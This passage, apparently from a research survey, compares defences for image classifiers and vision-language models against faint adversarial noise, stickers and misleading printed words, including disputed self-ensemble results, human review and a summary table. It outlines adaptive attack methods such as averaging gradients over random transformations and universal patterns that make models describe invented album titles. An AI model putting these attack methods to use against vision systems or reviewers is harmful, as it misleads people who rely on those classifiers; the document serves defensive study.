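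In these tests the attacker had the model's weights but did not know about the transformations. Carlini and colleagues would object that a defender should assume the attacker knows about them. Such an attacker could average the gradient over many random transformations, as Brown and colleagues did to make a patch work at any angle.

Misleading words are likely to survive this treatment better than noise does, because a slightly tilted word keeps its meaning. In the QuISE tests, blurring, rotating or shrinking the misleading text helped only a little. This evidence is indirect, because those edits changed only the text and the models were different.

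In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a more ambitious method. Their software makes copies of a picture at several resolutions, adds random noise and small shifts, and feeds the whole stack to one network. Simple classifiers attached to several of the network's layers then score the labels. The software combines these scores in a way that resembles taking a median, so badly wrong scores from one layer cannot override the rest. This is called a self-ensemble because all the scores come from the same network.

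Lowering an image's resolution should weaken fine noise. If the noise moves each pixel by 8 steps in a random direction, the average over a block of 8 by 8 pixels typically moves by only 8 ÷ √64, or 1 step. An attacker can keep the full 8 steps by moving the whole block in the same direction, but people can see a pattern of large blocks more easily. An attack that works at every resolution therefore has to contain coarse shapes.

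Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported accuracy under attack of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at a budget of 8/255, without adversarial training. With some adversarial training, they reported about 78% on CIFAR-10, which would have beaten every entry on RobustBench.

Later that year, a team that included Nicholas Carlini, Francesco Croce and Florian Tramèr disputed this. They argued that the random changes and the voting method hid useful gradients, so standard attacks failed even though the network was not robust. They reported that an attack adapted to the defence reduced accuracy to below 15% on both collections.

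Fort replied in January 2025 that a mistake in the attack's code had let some changes reach up to 20 times the budget, or 160 steps instead of 8. He wrote that the defence kept "non-trivial robustness" when the limit was enforced. He added that properly limited attacks often changed the picture in ways that made sense to people, which raises the same doubt about the original labels as Bartoldson and colleagues' human test.

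If Fort is right about the mistake, the attackers' first figures were too low. But "non-trivial" is a much weaker claim than 72%, and the method did not displace Bartoldson and colleagues' entry from the top of RobustBench. Coarse copies plausibly force an attacker to make coarser changes, but the evidence doesn't yet show that the method rivals adversarial training.

Using several resolutions might also help with pictures that contain two readings. The models in the DecoyBench tests read the Decoy Font's shaded text almost perfectly once the picture was small enough. A system that read each picture at several sizes and reported every text it found could therefore recover both messages. Nobody appears to have tested this inference with a self-ensemble, and the voting would need to change because it produces only one answer.

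The same idea might work against a sticky note. Shrinking a photograph can make handwriting illegible while a clock is still recognisable, so predictions from the low-resolution copies would favour "clock". This defence would fail if the word were as large as the object, and it would make the system worse at reading true labels.

### People as a safeguard

Companies often send doubtful pictures to human reviewers, who can say what a picture shows or notice that someone has altered it. Reviewers who name the object protect against both kinds of attack, unless the change is strong enough to alter what they see themselves. They can recognise a panda without noticing the faint noise added to the picture, because the animal still looks like a panda to them. They also would not call an apple an iPod because of a paper label with "iPod" written on it.

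Noticing an alteration is harder. In the test described earlier, people who were looking for altered pictures missed more than half of the attacked ones, even at a budget of 16 steps. Reviewers who missed that many could not reliably detect noise.

People do better against some attacks whose makers claim that nobody will notice them. In 2025 Dren Fazlija and colleagues published *SCOOTER*, a method for testing such claims with human participants. It covers attacks that try to keep the picture looking natural instead of limiting how far pixel values may move. The researchers tested three attacks that change colours and three that use an image generator. For all six, the 346 participants could tell the resulting pictures from real ones.

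An attack that people can detect in a test may still escape notice in practice. Test participants know that some pictures are fake, while a moderator may have a few seconds and a different question to answer. In the phishing study by Yuan and colleagues, people rarely mentioned an altered background, even though they were looking for phishing. *SCOOTER* also tried GPT-4o as a substitute for human judges, but the model consistently detected only four of the six attacks.

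Human review also depends on software to choose which cases people see. If staff see only the cases with middling scores, as with the phishing detector described earlier, they never see an attack that makes the model confidently wrong. Sending them a random sample of confident decisions as well would catch some of these attacks, but it would give them more work.

### Defences made for patches and words

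The table compares the defences. "Untested" means that none of these studies reports a result for that pairing, though other researchers may have tested it.

| Defence | Faint noise | Patches and stickers | Misleading words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training of a classifier | Large gain | Very little help | Untested |
| CLIP with FARE or TeCoA | Resists transferred L∞ noise; partial protection with full access | No protection | Less accurate than ordinary CLIP |
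| Web-scale adversarially trained encoder in LLaVA | Large gain | Untested | Reported gain |
| Random transformations | Large gain if the attacker doesn't know of them | Untested | Untested; similar edits to the text helped little |
| Multi-resolution self-ensemble | Disputed | Untested | Untested |
| Training on repainted pictures | Almost no gain | Untested | Untested |
| PatchCleanser | Untested; guarantee doesn't apply | Guaranteed for 62.1% of ImageNet test pictures | Untested; guarantee covers a small enough note |
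| Dyslexify | Untested | Untested | Gain of 17 to 22 points |
| QuISE | Untested | Untested | Corrects 68% to 75% of errors |

Most of the gaps are in the column for patches and the rows for defences against words. The nearest evidence on the reverse direction comes from the training against movement and strong warping described above, which gave no protection against noise. People can see movement and warping, and sometimes make them by hand. Neither defence was aimed at stickers or words, but both results show that a network can learn to withstand large visible changes without becoming any less sensitive to tiny ones.

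PatchCleanser is also unlikely to work against noise, because it relies on at least one mask hiding the whole attack. If noise covers the entire picture, every masked copy still contains nearly all of it. The network may then give every copy the same wrong label, which PatchCleanser would return. A mask might happen to disrupt the noise, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

A sticky note, by contrast, is a kind of patch, so the guarantee can cover it if one mask hides the whole note. But the published figure for ImageNet is for a square patch only about 14% as wide as the picture. Many notes in real attacks would be larger, and the larger masks needed to cover them would hide more of the object.

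QuISE replaces text. An ordinary noisy photograph of a panda contains no text, so QuISE would leave the noise in place. Any protection would have to come from small side effects of editing the picture.

Dyslexify's effect on pixel noise is harder to predict. Noise could still act through the attention heads that Dyslexify leaves in place, but some noise computed against CLIP seems to exploit the model's ability to read. Huang and colleagues found that many of their universal patterns looked like buildings mixed with nonsensical lettering, although the program had no instruction to draw either. When they added one such pattern to landscape photographs, several VLMs described book or album covers and made up titles for them.

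If those letter-like shapes help the patterns work, an encoder with its reading heads removed should resist the patterns better than ordinary CLIP does. Otherwise, removing the heads should make no difference. Huang and colleagues released their patterns with the code to apply them, so researchers could run this test on an edited encoder without computing a new attack.
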